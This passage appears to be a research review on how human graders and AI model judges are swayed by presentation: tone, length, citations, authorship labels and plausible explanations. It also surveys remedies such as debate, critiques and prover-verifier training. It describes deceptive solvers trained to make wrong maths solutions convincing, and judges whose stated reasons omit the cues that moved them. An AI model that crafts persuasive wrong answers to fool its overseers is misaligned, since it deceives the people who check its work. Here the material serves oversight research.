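The participants therefore noticed whether an explanation was accurate, but gave its accuracy too much weight as evidence for the conclusion. This fits the idea that expertise protects graders from only some misleading cues. Irrelevant citations and faulty explanations put physicians off, but sound-looking support for a wrong answer still convinced many of them. Neither experiment varied terminology or the form of the argument, however. Physicians who read a source were also trying to check the answer, so those who were misled were not simply reacting to presentation.

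Specialists may also distrust AI answers in general. Medical Economics reports that highly trained experts are the most likely to override an algorithm, even when told that it is more accurate. In a study by Shekar and colleagues, six physicians who didn't know who had written the answers rated GPT-3's about as highly as the doctors', while three others who did know rated GPT-3's lower for accuracy, strength and completeness. Marking down every answer labeled as AI makes graders stricter but no better at spotting errors.

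### Does more time help?

The most direct way to test whether time protects graders would be to give comparable graders the same answers with different time limits. No experiment on how AI answers are presented seems to have done this. Wen and colleagues gave graders on the reading task three minutes for answers from both versions of the model, and Qazi and colleagues allowed everyone an average of 12.5 minutes per case. Equal limits make the comparison between answers fair, but they don't show what a longer limit would change.

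Suppose that a grader misses 40% of errors in three minutes. Some errors may be impossible to find with the materials at hand, however long the grader looks. If m is the share of such errors and r is the share of the findable errors that the grader still misses after each further three minutes, the share missed after T minutes is:

misses = m + (1 − m) × r^(T/3)

Suppose a grader misses 40% of errors at three minutes. If every error is findable (m = 0, r = 0.4), the grader would miss about 3% with 12 minutes. If a quarter of the errors are impossible to find (m = 0.25, r = 0.2), the grader would still miss 25% with 12 minutes. A study that uses only a three-minute limit can't be used to distinguish these two cases.

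Whether a grader can find an error depends on what they can check the answer against. A few more minutes with the case notes would be enough to discover that the invented muscle test wasn't in them. But a lay reader could study the answer about lung surgery all afternoon without learning that the usual treatment is a drainage tube, unless they could look it up.

To learn whether extra time helps graders, researchers need to vary the time limit, not just record how long graders choose to spend. Graders tend to spend longer on difficult or suspicious answers, so longer times can go with more errors even if the extra time helps. For example, Wen and colleagues' programming graders spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and still missed more of the bugs.

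The closest evidence comes from experiments by Shaw and Nave in 2026, which Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) summarise in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. Shaw and Nave secretly varied whether an AI assistant was right. People who consulted it when it was wrong became less accurate but more confident, and time pressure didn't eliminate this effect. However, participants were answering questions with the assistant's help, not grading answers, and the effect might still shrink if people had plenty of time.

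### Does paying for accuracy help?

Marcoccia and colleagues ran five experiments with 3,132 people to test whether AI advice makes people less willing to say "I don't know", and whether money changes this. Everyone answered the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an animated version of *Momo*, and could decline to answer. The researchers chose details that rarely appear in online text, so the model they used was almost always wrong. In three of the experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining.

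| Experiment | Payment for accuracy | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

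*Shares of all questions, from Marcoccia and colleagues. In experiment 4, the AI's answer appeared automatically; in the others, people could ask for it.*

Without payment, access to the AI cut the share of right answers from 27.5% to 9.2% across the last three experiments. People with the AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so some must have given up answers they knew or could have worked out.

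Paying people for accuracy raised the share of right answers among those with the AI by 5 to 7 points in each experiment, but they still did much worse than people without it. Part of the improvement probably came from people using the AI less. In experiment 2, they asked for its advice on an average of 4.93 of the six questions when they were paid for accuracy, compared with 5.44 when they were not.

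The payment rule also shows why money has limited effect. It gave people a good reason to avoid mistakes, but they didn't realise they were making them. As with the negative scores in First Proof's third round, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 50%. In experiment 2, people who had the AI and were paid for accuracy reported an average confidence of 73.5 out of 100. If they had been right 73.5% of the time, they would have gained about 4.7 cents per answer. They actually got 17% of the questions right and about 81% wrong, and so lost an average of about 6.4 cents per question.

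In experiments 3 and 4, payment did not change the share of right answers among people without the AI, as one would expect if they either knew the detail or didn't.

These experiments tested the effect of having an AI answer. Everyone with the AI saw its usual kind of answer, so the results don't show whether confident answers are more convincing than hesitant ones, or long answers more convincing than short ones. They also don't show how well people told good advice from bad, because the advice was almost never right. The stakes were small, and larger ones might have more effect. Wen and colleagues' graders earned more for correct verdicts and still accepted many wrong answers, but the study had no comparison group without the bonus, so it doesn't show whether the bonus helped.

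### Which kinds of expertise have direct support?

Time and money can help graders use what they know, but they can't supply missing knowledge. To learn which knowledge protects a grader, researchers have to compare people who have it with people who don't.

There is little evidence that general education protects graders. All of Eriksson's participants had postgraduate degrees, but those in the humanities and social sciences still rated research higher when it contained a meaningless equation.

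There is better evidence that domain knowledge protects graders. Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians with an AI that diagnosed skin conditions. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, explanations written by a language model raised lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI was wrong and gave a convincing rationale.

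The gap between lay people and physicians is hard to interpret because they did different tasks. TechFeed reports that the lay people distinguished melanoma from ordinary moles, while the physicians chose among four other conditions. Medical students are a better comparison because they did the same task as the physicians, and they deferred to wrong advice more than the physicians did. But experienced physicians know more medicine and have also seen more cases of these particular diseases, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of domain knowledge from that of knowing the exact point in question.

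Physicians did defer more to the AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. This may help explain why physicians resisted bad advice in this study but not in the experiment by Barrit and colleagues, where the AI took part throughout a series of decisions and tried to persuade them. The difference in experience between a student and a practising doctor may also matter more than the difference between one specialist and another.

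Pathologists seldom adopted an AI's mistakes in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a randomised crossover trial in which they reviewed cases with and without AI help. The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted reviews, and in 12 of those 120 (10%) the pathologist adopted the error and got wrong a case they would otherwise have got right. The rate would be higher if it excluded cases the pathologist would have got wrong anyway. Pathologists can check a prediction against the tissue, whereas a physician reading about a case has to rely on the description.

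Outside medicine, the comparisons are weaker. Kabir and colleagues found no significant link between expertise and missed errors, but a study of only 12 programmers could easily fail to detect one. All the participants in Kaufman and colleagues' experiment knew Python, but they still judged assertions poorly.

Graders should be best protected when they already know the fact that an answer gets wrong, and the best examples come from mathematics. When ChatGPT 5.5 Pro attributed a theorem to a paper that doesn't contain it, all three First Proof referees noticed. But this is a single case with no comparison group. Researchers could test the idea by teaching half of the graders the relevant fact and giving the others an equally long lesson on a related subject.

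Practice in grading AI output has the least evidence behind it as a protection. The course on AI in the trial by Qazi and colleagues didn't fully protect participants, and because everyone took it, the results can't show whether it helped. Practice could even make graders more lenient, as it may have done for the code reviewers in *Habituation at the Gate*. Graders who never find out which of their verdicts were wrong can't learn which cues to stop trusting.

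## Are people and model judges fooled by the same features?

Developers often use a model judge to replace human graders or to check their verdicts. The check adds little if the judge and the graders accept the same wrong answers.

### Why to expect both overlap and differences

Model judges learn from text that people wrote, and developers often train them further on people's preferences. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) traced how this training can pass on a bias. They examined 2,500 pairs of answers from data used to train four reward models. When only one answer in a pair contained jargon, people had chosen it 54.4% of the time. For lists, the figure was 65.5%.

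The researchers then used RATE's double rewriting to make pairs that differed mainly in one feature, and had three people judge each of 100 pairs per feature. The reward models disagreed with the majority of people on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness, and chose the jargon-filled or vague version far more often than people did. On average, people slightly disliked the features in these pairs. The training answers with jargon may therefore have been better for other reasons, and the reward models learned to reward the jargon itself.

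Model judges should also differ from people in some ways. A model processes every word of an answer, doesn't get tired, and can draw on facts about more subjects than most graders can. But a phrase that a person would ignore can change a model's verdict, as when EMBER's judges rejected hedged answers that matched the reference.

### People and models judging the same errors

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways, varying the length, factual errors and quality of English. One false answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. The evaluators were 377 crowdworkers, 20 "experts" (people with a master's degree from an English-speaking country) and two models. They saw two answers side by side and chose the better one or declared a tie.

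The researchers summarised the choices as Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the gap between two ratings predicts the result of a match. If the wrong answer has rating W and the right one has rating R, the wrong answer's expected score is:

1 / (1 + 10^((R − W)/400))

A win counts as 1 and a tie as a half. The table applies this formula to a long, well-written answer with several major factual errors.

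| Evaluator | Against an equally long, well-written right answer | Against a right answer half as long | Against a right answer with poor grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 41% | 58% | 51% |
| Experts | 17% | 31% | 22% |
| GPT-4 | 3% | 21% | 63% |
| Claude-1 | 12% | 40% | 61% |

*Expected score of the wrong answer, calculated from Wu and Aji's ratings.*

GPT-4 almost always preferred the right answer when both answers were equally well presented, but it tended to prefer the wrong one when the right one had poor grammar. The experts mostly chose the right answer despite its poor grammar, though their figures come from only 200 comparisons. Crowdworkers barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones in any of the three types of comparison, but they declared more ties than the models did, which pulls their figures towards 50%.

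These are preferences, and a judge can prefer an answer without believing it. In its written reasons, GPT-4 sometimes identified the factual errors but still chose the longer answer over a short, correct one. The models were also told to consider the level of detail.

Chen and colleagues made a similar comparison in *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024), using planted errors, fake references and rich formatting. According to *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026), the fake references and rich formatting swayed both people and models. Other tests found similar weaknesses in models. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) reports that model judges were harsh on a sarcastic tone but fairly lenient on major factual errors. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had more trouble detecting subtler planted errors.

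### What has changed in newer judges

*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces CALM, which tests model judges for 12 biases. They include favouring an answer because of its position, its length, a fake citation, an emotional tone, a famous model's name or a claim that most people prefer it. For most biases, CALM adds the cue and measures the share of verdicts that stay the same.

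The share of verdicts a judge keeps after fake citations are added is misleading on its own, because a judge may change its verdict when asked the same question again. GPT-4-Turbo kept 84.6% of its verdicts with fake citations and 85.6% when the question was simply repeated, so the citations had almost no net effect. ChatGPT kept 66.2% with fake citations and 90.6% on repetition, so the citations lowered its consistency by about 24 points.

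In October 2026, Lukassen and colleagues applied nine of CALM's tests to seven model judges and eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. They corrected for chance by subtracting the verdicts that changed on repetition. They also placed some cues on the better answer as well as the worse one, because a judge that penalises a cue, rather than rewarding it, makes mistakes when the better answer has it.

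| Cue | Judge | No cue | Cue on worse answer | Cue on better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citation | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 59% | 47% | 65% |
| | Five 2026 judges | 67% | 89% | 31% |
| | Typed decision models | 66% | 81% | 41% |
| Padding | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86% | 72% | 95% |
| | Five 2026 judges | 97% | 98% | 85% |
| | Typed decision models | 99% | 99% | 94% |
| Emotional tone | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 87% | 82% | 71% |
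| | Five 2026 judges | 97% | 99% | 30% |
| | Typed decision models | 99% | 100% | 42% |

*Share of verdicts for the better answer, from Lukassen and colleagues. Figures for groups are medians.*

GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded invented citations and padding, but the 2026 judges penalise both. People seem to differ from the newer judges on citations, which slightly raised people's trust in answers in experiments by Ding and colleagues and by Li and Aral. However, most of the citations in those experiments were genuine links, while many of the invented ones were easy to doubt. It is reasonable to penalise, for example, one that credited Nelson Mandela with saying that the last step of a bird's development is to leave the nest.

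Some older biases have nearly disappeared. Swapping the order of the answers changed 37% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's verdicts and 21% of GPT-4o's beyond chance, but at most 6% of any 2026 judge's. It still changed between 8% and 24% of the typed decision models' verdicts.

The tests of padding and tone don't show whether judges accept wrong answers, because both answers in each pair were correct. For example, one "worse" answer gave the right price of a pen in slang. Rewriting an answer in an angry or fearful tone may also have made it less clear. Nobody asked people to judge the same rewrites.

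In CALM's test of broken reasoning, a model rewrote the better answer so that it reached the right result through nonsense, such as dividing a book's price in another reality by a number of unicorn horns. The 2026 judges correctly switched to the other answer in 89% to 97% of cases, compared with 62% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Judges failed to switch in the remaining cases even though the nonsense was obvious. A bluffed step in an otherwise sound proof would be much harder to spot.

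### Labels that say who wrote an answer, or when

Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, gave 556 people and 13 models the same task with the same labels. The task was to choose which of two passages better matched a literary style. One passage was by the French writer Raymond Queneau, in translation, and the other was by GPT-4. People chose GPT-4's passage 47.8% of the time when the passages were correctly labelled and 61.5% when the labels were swapped. Models chose it 29.8% and 64.1% of the time. Both favoured the passage labelled as human work, but swapping the labels shifted the models' choices by 34 percentage points and people's by 14.

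*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested the effect of labels on 100 pairs of explanations of factual questions and 100 pairs of stories. When the first explanation was labelled as written in 2025 and the second in 1950, GPT-4o chose the first 72% of the time. When the labels were swapped, it chose the first 42% of the time. The same swap changed Gemini 2.5 Flash's choices by 16 points. Labelling one explanation as an expert's and the other as from an unknown source changed GPT-4o's choices by 18 points. The other effects on explanations were 3 to 7 points, which could be due to chance with only 100 pairs.

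Dates and expertise can be real evidence. An explanation from 1950 is more likely to be out of date, so a judge that can't settle a point from the text has some reason to prefer the newer one. The experiment also didn't establish which answers were correct, so it doesn't show that the date and expertise labels led either model to choose more wrong answers.

Labels have much less effect in some other tasks. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025), attributing a statement to a person or a language model moved models' agreement scores by less than 1%, possibly because a small nudge barely changes a score on a scale but can reverse a choice between two similar answers. Lukassen and colleagues found a similar pattern in most of their tests of typed decision models. Cues reversed 30% of the verdicts a model had given with a probability below 0.6,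 but only 3% of those above 0.9.

### Do judges' reasons mention what moved them?

In Marioriyad and colleagues' experiment, the judges gave a short reason for each verdict. They praised qualities such as clarity and completeness but never mentioned the labels, so a developer who read the reasons would have had no sign that the labels affected the verdicts.

A rate of zero somewhat overstates the problem, because the labels left many verdicts unchanged and a judge need not mention a label that made no difference. But swapping the dates changed GPT-4o's choices on a net 30 of 100 pairs, and the reasons for those verdicts should have mentioned the dates.

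Judges do mention some cues. Ye and colleagues found that judges openly favoured answers with citations, even fake ones, but never gave refinement as a reason when they scored refined answers higher. Lukassen and colleagues print a reply in which Claude Sonnet 5.5 notes the claim that 90% of people prefer one answer, dismisses it because popularity is not accuracy, and chooses the other answer. This is only one example, but it suggests stated reasons can be useful for some cues and judges.

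*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested whether cues change a judge's explanation even when its verdict stays the same. Five small open models compared summaries of documents. In most of the tests, the same model had paraphrased both summaries, so neither was better. The researchers labelled one summary as a language model's work and the other as an older program's, and swapped the labels.

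They conclude that judges substantially rewrote their explanations to fit the labels, but their numbers are hard to accept. They measured the difference between two explanations as (1 − cos) / 2, where cos is the similarity of the texts' numerical representations. Identical texts score 0 and unrelated texts about 0.5. They report scores of about 0.75 to 0.81, which would make two explanations of the same verdict less alike than unrelated texts. Also, at most about 43% of the explanations leaned towards the label, when chance would give about 50%.

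The paper's results for style are more plausible. Under an ordinary prompt, padding one summary or making it sound more confident moved 4% to 11% of verdicts towards it. Asking the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding raised this to 8% to 14%. When the judge had to record supporting quotations before giving scores, the shift was at most 2%. The paper gives no margins of error, and larger models may behave differently.

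### Comparing the features

The table shows whether there is evidence that each feature makes people or model judges accept more wrong answers, or choose them over right ones. "Mixed" means the results conflict or are indirect.

| Feature | People | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Confident tone | Mixed: crowdworkers missed more errors, but tone had little effect on trust in medical advice | Mixed: added phrases of certainty didn't help wrong answers in EMBER, but tone swayed small judges |
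| No hedges | Mixed: hedges lowered acceptance, but hardly affected graders with a reference answer | Supported |
| Length | Supported, by ratings of confidence | Mixed: depends on the judge, and newer ones penalise padding |
| Lists and headings | Untested apart from preferences | Mixed: tests combine them with length |
| Invented citations | Untested apart from trust | Untested: newer judges penalise obvious ones |
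| Selected true facts | Untested in graders | Mixed: models drew unsupported conclusions, some of which may have been true |
| Plausible explanation | Supported | Supported |
| Jargon | Untested apart from satisfaction and perceived quality | Untested apart from preferences |
| Bluffed proof steps | Untested: experts miss some errors, but nobody has varied the wording | Untested: older judges gave inflated scores, but nobody has varied the wording |
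| Hard-to-read code | Supported, but possibly because people accepted more code of all kinds | Mixed: effects vary with the change |
| Author labels | Mixed: little effect in code review | Mixed: strong effects on some preferences, little on verdicts about code |

Plausible explanations are the only feature in the table with evidence of misleading both people and model judges. The evidence comes from separate experiments with different questions, so it doesn't show that the same explanations mislead both.

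### When two evaluators miss the same errors

Suppose two evaluators each accept 20% of wrong answers, and an answer passes only if both accept it. If their errors are independent, 4% of wrong answers pass (0.2 × 0.2). If they always accept the same wrong answers, 20% pass, and the second evaluator catches nothing that the first missed.

A surface feature that sways both evaluators makes their errors coincide more often. Suppose that half of the wrong answers are polished, and that each evaluator accepts 35% of the polished ones and 5% of the plain ones, which is still 20% overall. If their errors are otherwise independent, the share of wrong answers that both accept is:

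(0.35² + 0.05²) / 2 = 6.25%

If the second evaluator instead disfavors polish, accepting 5% of the polished wrong answers and 35% of the plain ones, both evaluators accept only 0.35 × 0.05 = 1.75% of wrong answers. The gap widens if a model learns to polish every answer, because two evaluators that both favor polish then accept 12.25% of wrong answers, while the mismatched pair still accepts 1.75%.

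The evidence suggests that different model judges' errors are far from independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two typed decision models with three recent model judges on chemistry answers, essays, chatbot replies and other material that people had already graded. On one decision model's most confident errors, 96.0% of the other judges' verdicts gave the same wrong answer, compared with 50.3% expected if errors were independent. For the other decision model, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

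Some of these "errors" may be faults in the human grades. When a judge confidently disagrees with a grade, the grade is more likely to be wrong, and other judges would be right to agree with the judge. But other research also suggests that models share errors. Rao and Callison-Burch cite a study of more than 350 models in which the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. Lukassen and colleagues found that cues tend to sway different judges on the same questions. When a cue changed one 2026 judge's verdict, it changed another's 30% of the time, compared with 10% when the first judge's verdict stayed the same.

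A model that checks its own answers may have the same problem. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) measured how often ten models agreed with themselves when evaluating what they had written. Models that agreed with themselves more also tended to reproduce more physician-confirmed clinical mistakes, so a model's approval of its own work is weak evidence that the work is right.

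A person and a model may make a better pair than two models. Wu and Aji measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.51 between GPT-4 and Claude-1, but only 0.09 to 0.14 between people and either model. But it was also only 0.08 between crowdworkers and experts, so much of the disagreement may come from careless or uncertain human verdicts. A grader who guesses makes errors that are independent of a model's, but also rejects many right answers. None of these studies counted how many wrong answers a person and a model judge both accept, which a developer needs to know before relying on one to back up the other.

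## What makes evaluators rely less on presentation?

A good remedy lowers the share of wrong answers that graders accept (F) without lowering the share of right answers they accept (H). Researchers have tried changing the grader's task, the information the grader has, the answers themselves, and the judge.

### Changing the task

Making graders more cautious can prevent some mistakes but also lose many right answers. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) had 16 graders choose between two answers to questions about long stories, or abstain. At first, the scoring made it worthwhile to answer when a grader was at least 60% sure. The researchers later raised this to 75% and told graders that abstaining was far better than making a mistake. Among graders who saw the story and some extracts, wrong choices fell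 from 17.1% to 13.7%, but right ones fell from 74.8% to 63.3%. Graders gave up about 3.4 right answers for each mistake they avoided, compared with about 4.4 if they had abstained at random.

Warning a judge about one cue may also just shift its preferences. In Yin and colleagues' test of warnings, model judges could have improved simply by favouring hesitant answers.

Another approach is cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can accept advice, for example by asking for their own answer first. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that it reduced overreliance on an AI's wrong recommendations more than explanations did. But people tended to like and trust the designs less when they performed better with them, and the benefit was greatest for people who enjoy effortful thinking. Lower overreliance also doesn't show whether people kept accepting good advice. Answering first doesn't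 fully protect people either, since the dermatologists studied by Chanda and colleagues answered first and still gave up 17 of 48 right answers when the AI was wrong.

Rubrics may work better when they require evidence than when they only list criteria. In the experiment by Tapwal and colleagues, style swayed small model judges less when they had to record supporting quotations than when they only had a list of qualities to consider. But the experiment doesn't show whether the judges got better at recognising good summaries.

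Separate scores for correctness and style help only if graders can judge the two separately. The evaluators Oliveira and colleagues studied often couldn't. First Proof's referees, who were specialists with time to check the mathematics, seem to have managed it, since they passed most of ProofCouncil's solutions even though they marked some down for exposition.

### References, hedges and citations

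A reference answer lets a grader compare content instead of judging by tone, which may be why EMBER's human graders hardly reacted to hedges. But references exist mainly for questions someone has already answered, and EMBER's model judges reacted to hedges more than the human graders did, even with references.

Rewriting every answer in one plain style should stop graders from favouring polish. But the rewriter may introduce new problems by dropping claims, correcting errors or making claims sound more certain. It may also remove useful information, such as hedges. In the earlier example, a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and hedges all 20 of its wrong answers and 10 of its right ones. A grader who knows nothing about the subject could accept only the unhedged answers, which would give an H of 87.5% and an F of zero. If the rewriter removed the hedges, that grader would have no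 way to tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

Real hedges are less reliable than this, but the tests by Zhou, Hwang and colleagues showed that they still carry information. Removing citations has a similar drawback because readers lose a means of checking the answer. In the experiment with real sources, adding those sources to plain answers raised agreement with right answers and lowered agreement with wrong ones. A rewriter should therefore keep citations that readers can open and hedges that reflect the model's actual uncertainty.

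### Debate between two advocates

A grader who can't check an answer can hear from someone with a reason to attack it. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two copies of GPT-4-Turbo, an older OpenAI model. Both copies read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. After three rounds, a grader who had not seen the story chose an answer. In the comparison condition, a single advocate argued for one answer, which was right half the time. Both conditions had the same total word limit, and software marked quotations that matched the story exactly.

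| Help | People | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| Single advocate | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

*Share of questions answered correctly, from Khan and colleagues.*

The researchers also made the advocates more persuasive by generating up to 32 versions of each argument and using the one that another model rated most convincing. Model judges became less accurate as a single advocate became more persuasive. In debates, more persuasive arguments made the judges more accurate, because the selection helped the side with the right answer more than the other side.

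Debate helps partly because an opponent can supply facts that an advocate leaves out. In the earlier example with ten facts, an advocate who shows only the four that support B makes the odds 16 to 1 for B. If the opponent shows all six that support A, the odds become 4 to 1 for A. If the opponent has room for only four, the odds are even, and the result depends on who picks stronger evidence. The graders' mistakes fit this account. They chose the wrong answer in 12% of debates, and in 67% of those cases the advocate for the right answer had picked poor quotations. With a single advocate, they chose the wrong answer 22% of the time, and in 74% of those cases they had failed to extract key evidence from the advocate.

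Model judges became less accurate without the quotations, in both debates and single-advocate sessions. When Khan and colleagues kept the quotations and removed the arguments, the judges were more accurate than when they had both, so the prose around the evidence mainly helped the wrong side. The software only confirmed that the quoted words appeared in the story, so it couldn't detect a real quotation used misleadingly. Some model judges accepted quotations marked as unverified, despite instructions not to.

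### Why other debates did not help

The value of quotations may explain why two earlier experiments found no benefit from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), professional writers argued for each answer and picked supporting extracts. The graders, 194 crowdworkers, had 90 seconds with the story. Adding the extracts made them more accurate, but adding the arguments as well did not improve their accuracy further. A quarter of those who completed a follow-up survey said they mistrusted the arguments.

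The two-turn experiment added rebuttals, gave graders up to five minutes per judgment, and again compared extracts alone with extracts plus arguments.

| What graders saw | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracts, first judgment | 74.8% | 17.1% | 8.0% |
| Extracts and arguments | 72.8% | 20.4% | 6.8% |
| Extracts, second judgment | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Extracts, arguments and rebuttals | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |

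*Results under the original scoring, from Parrish and colleagues. All graders could also see the story.*

The small differences between the groups were not significant. Unlike Khan's unaided graders, the comparison group already had evidence for both answers, so Khan's jump from 60% to 88% combines the effects of evidence and arguments. But debate also beat a single advocate who could quote the story, so evidence from both sides may matter most. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the experiments also differ in other ways, including whether people or models wrote the arguments.

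Other experiments have given mixed results. Si and colleagues found that showing arguments for both sides, instead of one explanation, lowered agreement with the model's wrong verdicts from 65% to 44%, but also with its right verdicts from 87% to 73%. People's ability to tell right verdicts from wrong ones (d′) stayed at about 0.75, and they mainly became less willing to agree with the model. Tang, Zhang and colleagues found that two debating models detected half-truths better than one model did, on a measure that also penalises false alarms.

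Debate might also work less well if a model is good at defending falsehoods. Khan and colleagues found that their advocates often conceded when assigned the wrong answer, and tried to prevent this by changing the prompts and choosing plausible wrong answers. They caution that models trained to be deceptive might behave differently.

### Model-written critiques

A critique can help a grader by pointing to a specific fault. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) found that people who saw a model's critiques identified more flaws of every severity, in about the same time. The largest increase was in minor flaws. These people also rated the answers lower, which could mean they judged more accurately, more harshly, or both.

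*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes a model trained to criticise code. Evaluators preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of cases where the code had naturally occurring errors. The model caught more bugs than paid reviewers did, and found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless".

But the critic sometimes invented bugs, which can lead graders to reject correct answers. If 90 of 100 programs are correct and a critic convincingly invents a bug in 10% of those, it misleads the grader about nine programs, almost as many as the ten incorrect ones there are to catch. People working with the critic found about as many bugs as the critic alone but reported fewer invented ones, apparently because they filtered out some of its false alarms.

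Critiques are most useful when a grader can check them. In an example from OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4*, a program restricts access to files in one folder by checking whether a file's path starts with the folder's name. The critic points out that someone could get around this check with a similarly named folder. A grader can confirm this by trying a path such as `/safedir2/notes` when the permitted folder is `/safedir`.

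Newer models still raise false alarms, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it checked data-analysis code. That test measured the model's own verdicts, so it doesn't show how many of the false alarms a person would have accepted.

### Training answers to be easier to check

Formal proof checking avoids the problem of persuasive prose by accepting only valid steps, but most answers aren't formal proofs. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, instead trained a model to write ordinary solutions that a much weaker model could check. They used school mathematics problems with known answers, and training went in rounds:

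1. The researchers trained a small verifier to distinguish right solutions from wrong ones.
2. They told a larger solver to be either helpful or deceptive. The helpful solver earned rewards for right solutions that convinced the verifier, and the deceptive solver for convincing wrong ones.
3. They added the new solutions to the training data and trained a fresh verifier.

Ideally, the verifier accepts every right solution from the helpful solver (H = 1) and rejects every wrong solution from any solver of the same kind (F = 0). In practice, the researchers looked for a high H and an F that stayed low when they trained new solvers to fool the verifier.

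OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) found that a solver trained only to get the right answer became hard to follow. It solved each problem in several ways, and late in training its text was largely unintelligible. In the study, 75 people each judged a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions, with up to 45 seconds per solution. Four who did no better than chance were excluded. Graders made nearly twice as many errors on the hard-to-follow solutions as on less optimised ones.

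With the helpful solver, graders' accuracy rose over the rounds and ended at about the level they had reached with the original model. The solver had also become much better at mathematics. Half of the solutions were right, so graders couldn't have improved their accuracy just by rejecting more solutions, right and wrong alike. But overall accuracy doesn't show whether H and F both improved.

The deceptive solver became better at fooling people. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so the father is 45. An early deceptive solution correctly found that Shawna is 9, then claimed that 5 × 9 = 36. A later one multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, making Shawna 15 and her father 75. Its arithmetic was correct, so a grader had to compare the solution with the problem to find the error.

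Graders' accuracy on deceptive solutions fell over the rounds, but this was a ten-person pilot with a one-minute limit. The graders saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue or practice may have affected the result. The evidence that training makes honest solutions easier to judge is therefore stronger than the evidence about deceptive ones. In the same pilot, rewarding a solver for convincing the verifier, regardless of correctness, did not significantly improve graders' accuracy.

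The method also limits how much the solver's accuracy improves, which Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. The helpful solver improved only about half as much in mathematics as a solver rewarded for correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried to avoid this by leaving the solver unchanged and training a second model to rewrite its solutions in a form that is easier to check. The rewritten solutions were right 56.9% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the originals. When they trained one model to do both jobs, it got only 22.3% right.

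The rewriting model kept the original final answer 99.8% of the time, so it rarely corrected wrong answers. It earned a positive reward for a convincing rewrite only if the original answer was right, which should reduce its tendency to make wrong answers convincing. But Kim and Lee did not test the rewritten solutions on people, and both of their models were small.

### Training judges to ignore style

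A judge can learn to rely less on presentation from training examples in which style and substance vary separately. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) proposes two kinds of training pairs. In the first, a model edits an answer to improve or worsen a relevant quality, such as accuracy, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version. In the second, the answers differ in style but not in relevant content, and the reward model learns to score them equally. Some of these neutral pairs match two answers with an unrelated question, so that neither answer is relevant.

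*OffsetBias* (2024) reports that adding training data aimed at known biases raised a small judge model's score on a bias test from 66.3% to 85.0%, and its score on the length items from 76.5% to 85.3%. Two older judges got every length item wrong, which suggests that the longer answer was always the worse one. If so, a judge could raise its score just by penalising length. As with RM-Bench's Hard pairs, a fair test would also include pairs in which the longer answer is right.

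Reward models can overcorrect for length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on school mathematics problems, using wrong answers of about 184 words and right ones of about 171. They then had a model lengthen the right answers to about 477 words. After this change, an older reward model chose the right answers more often, but several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, chose them less often.

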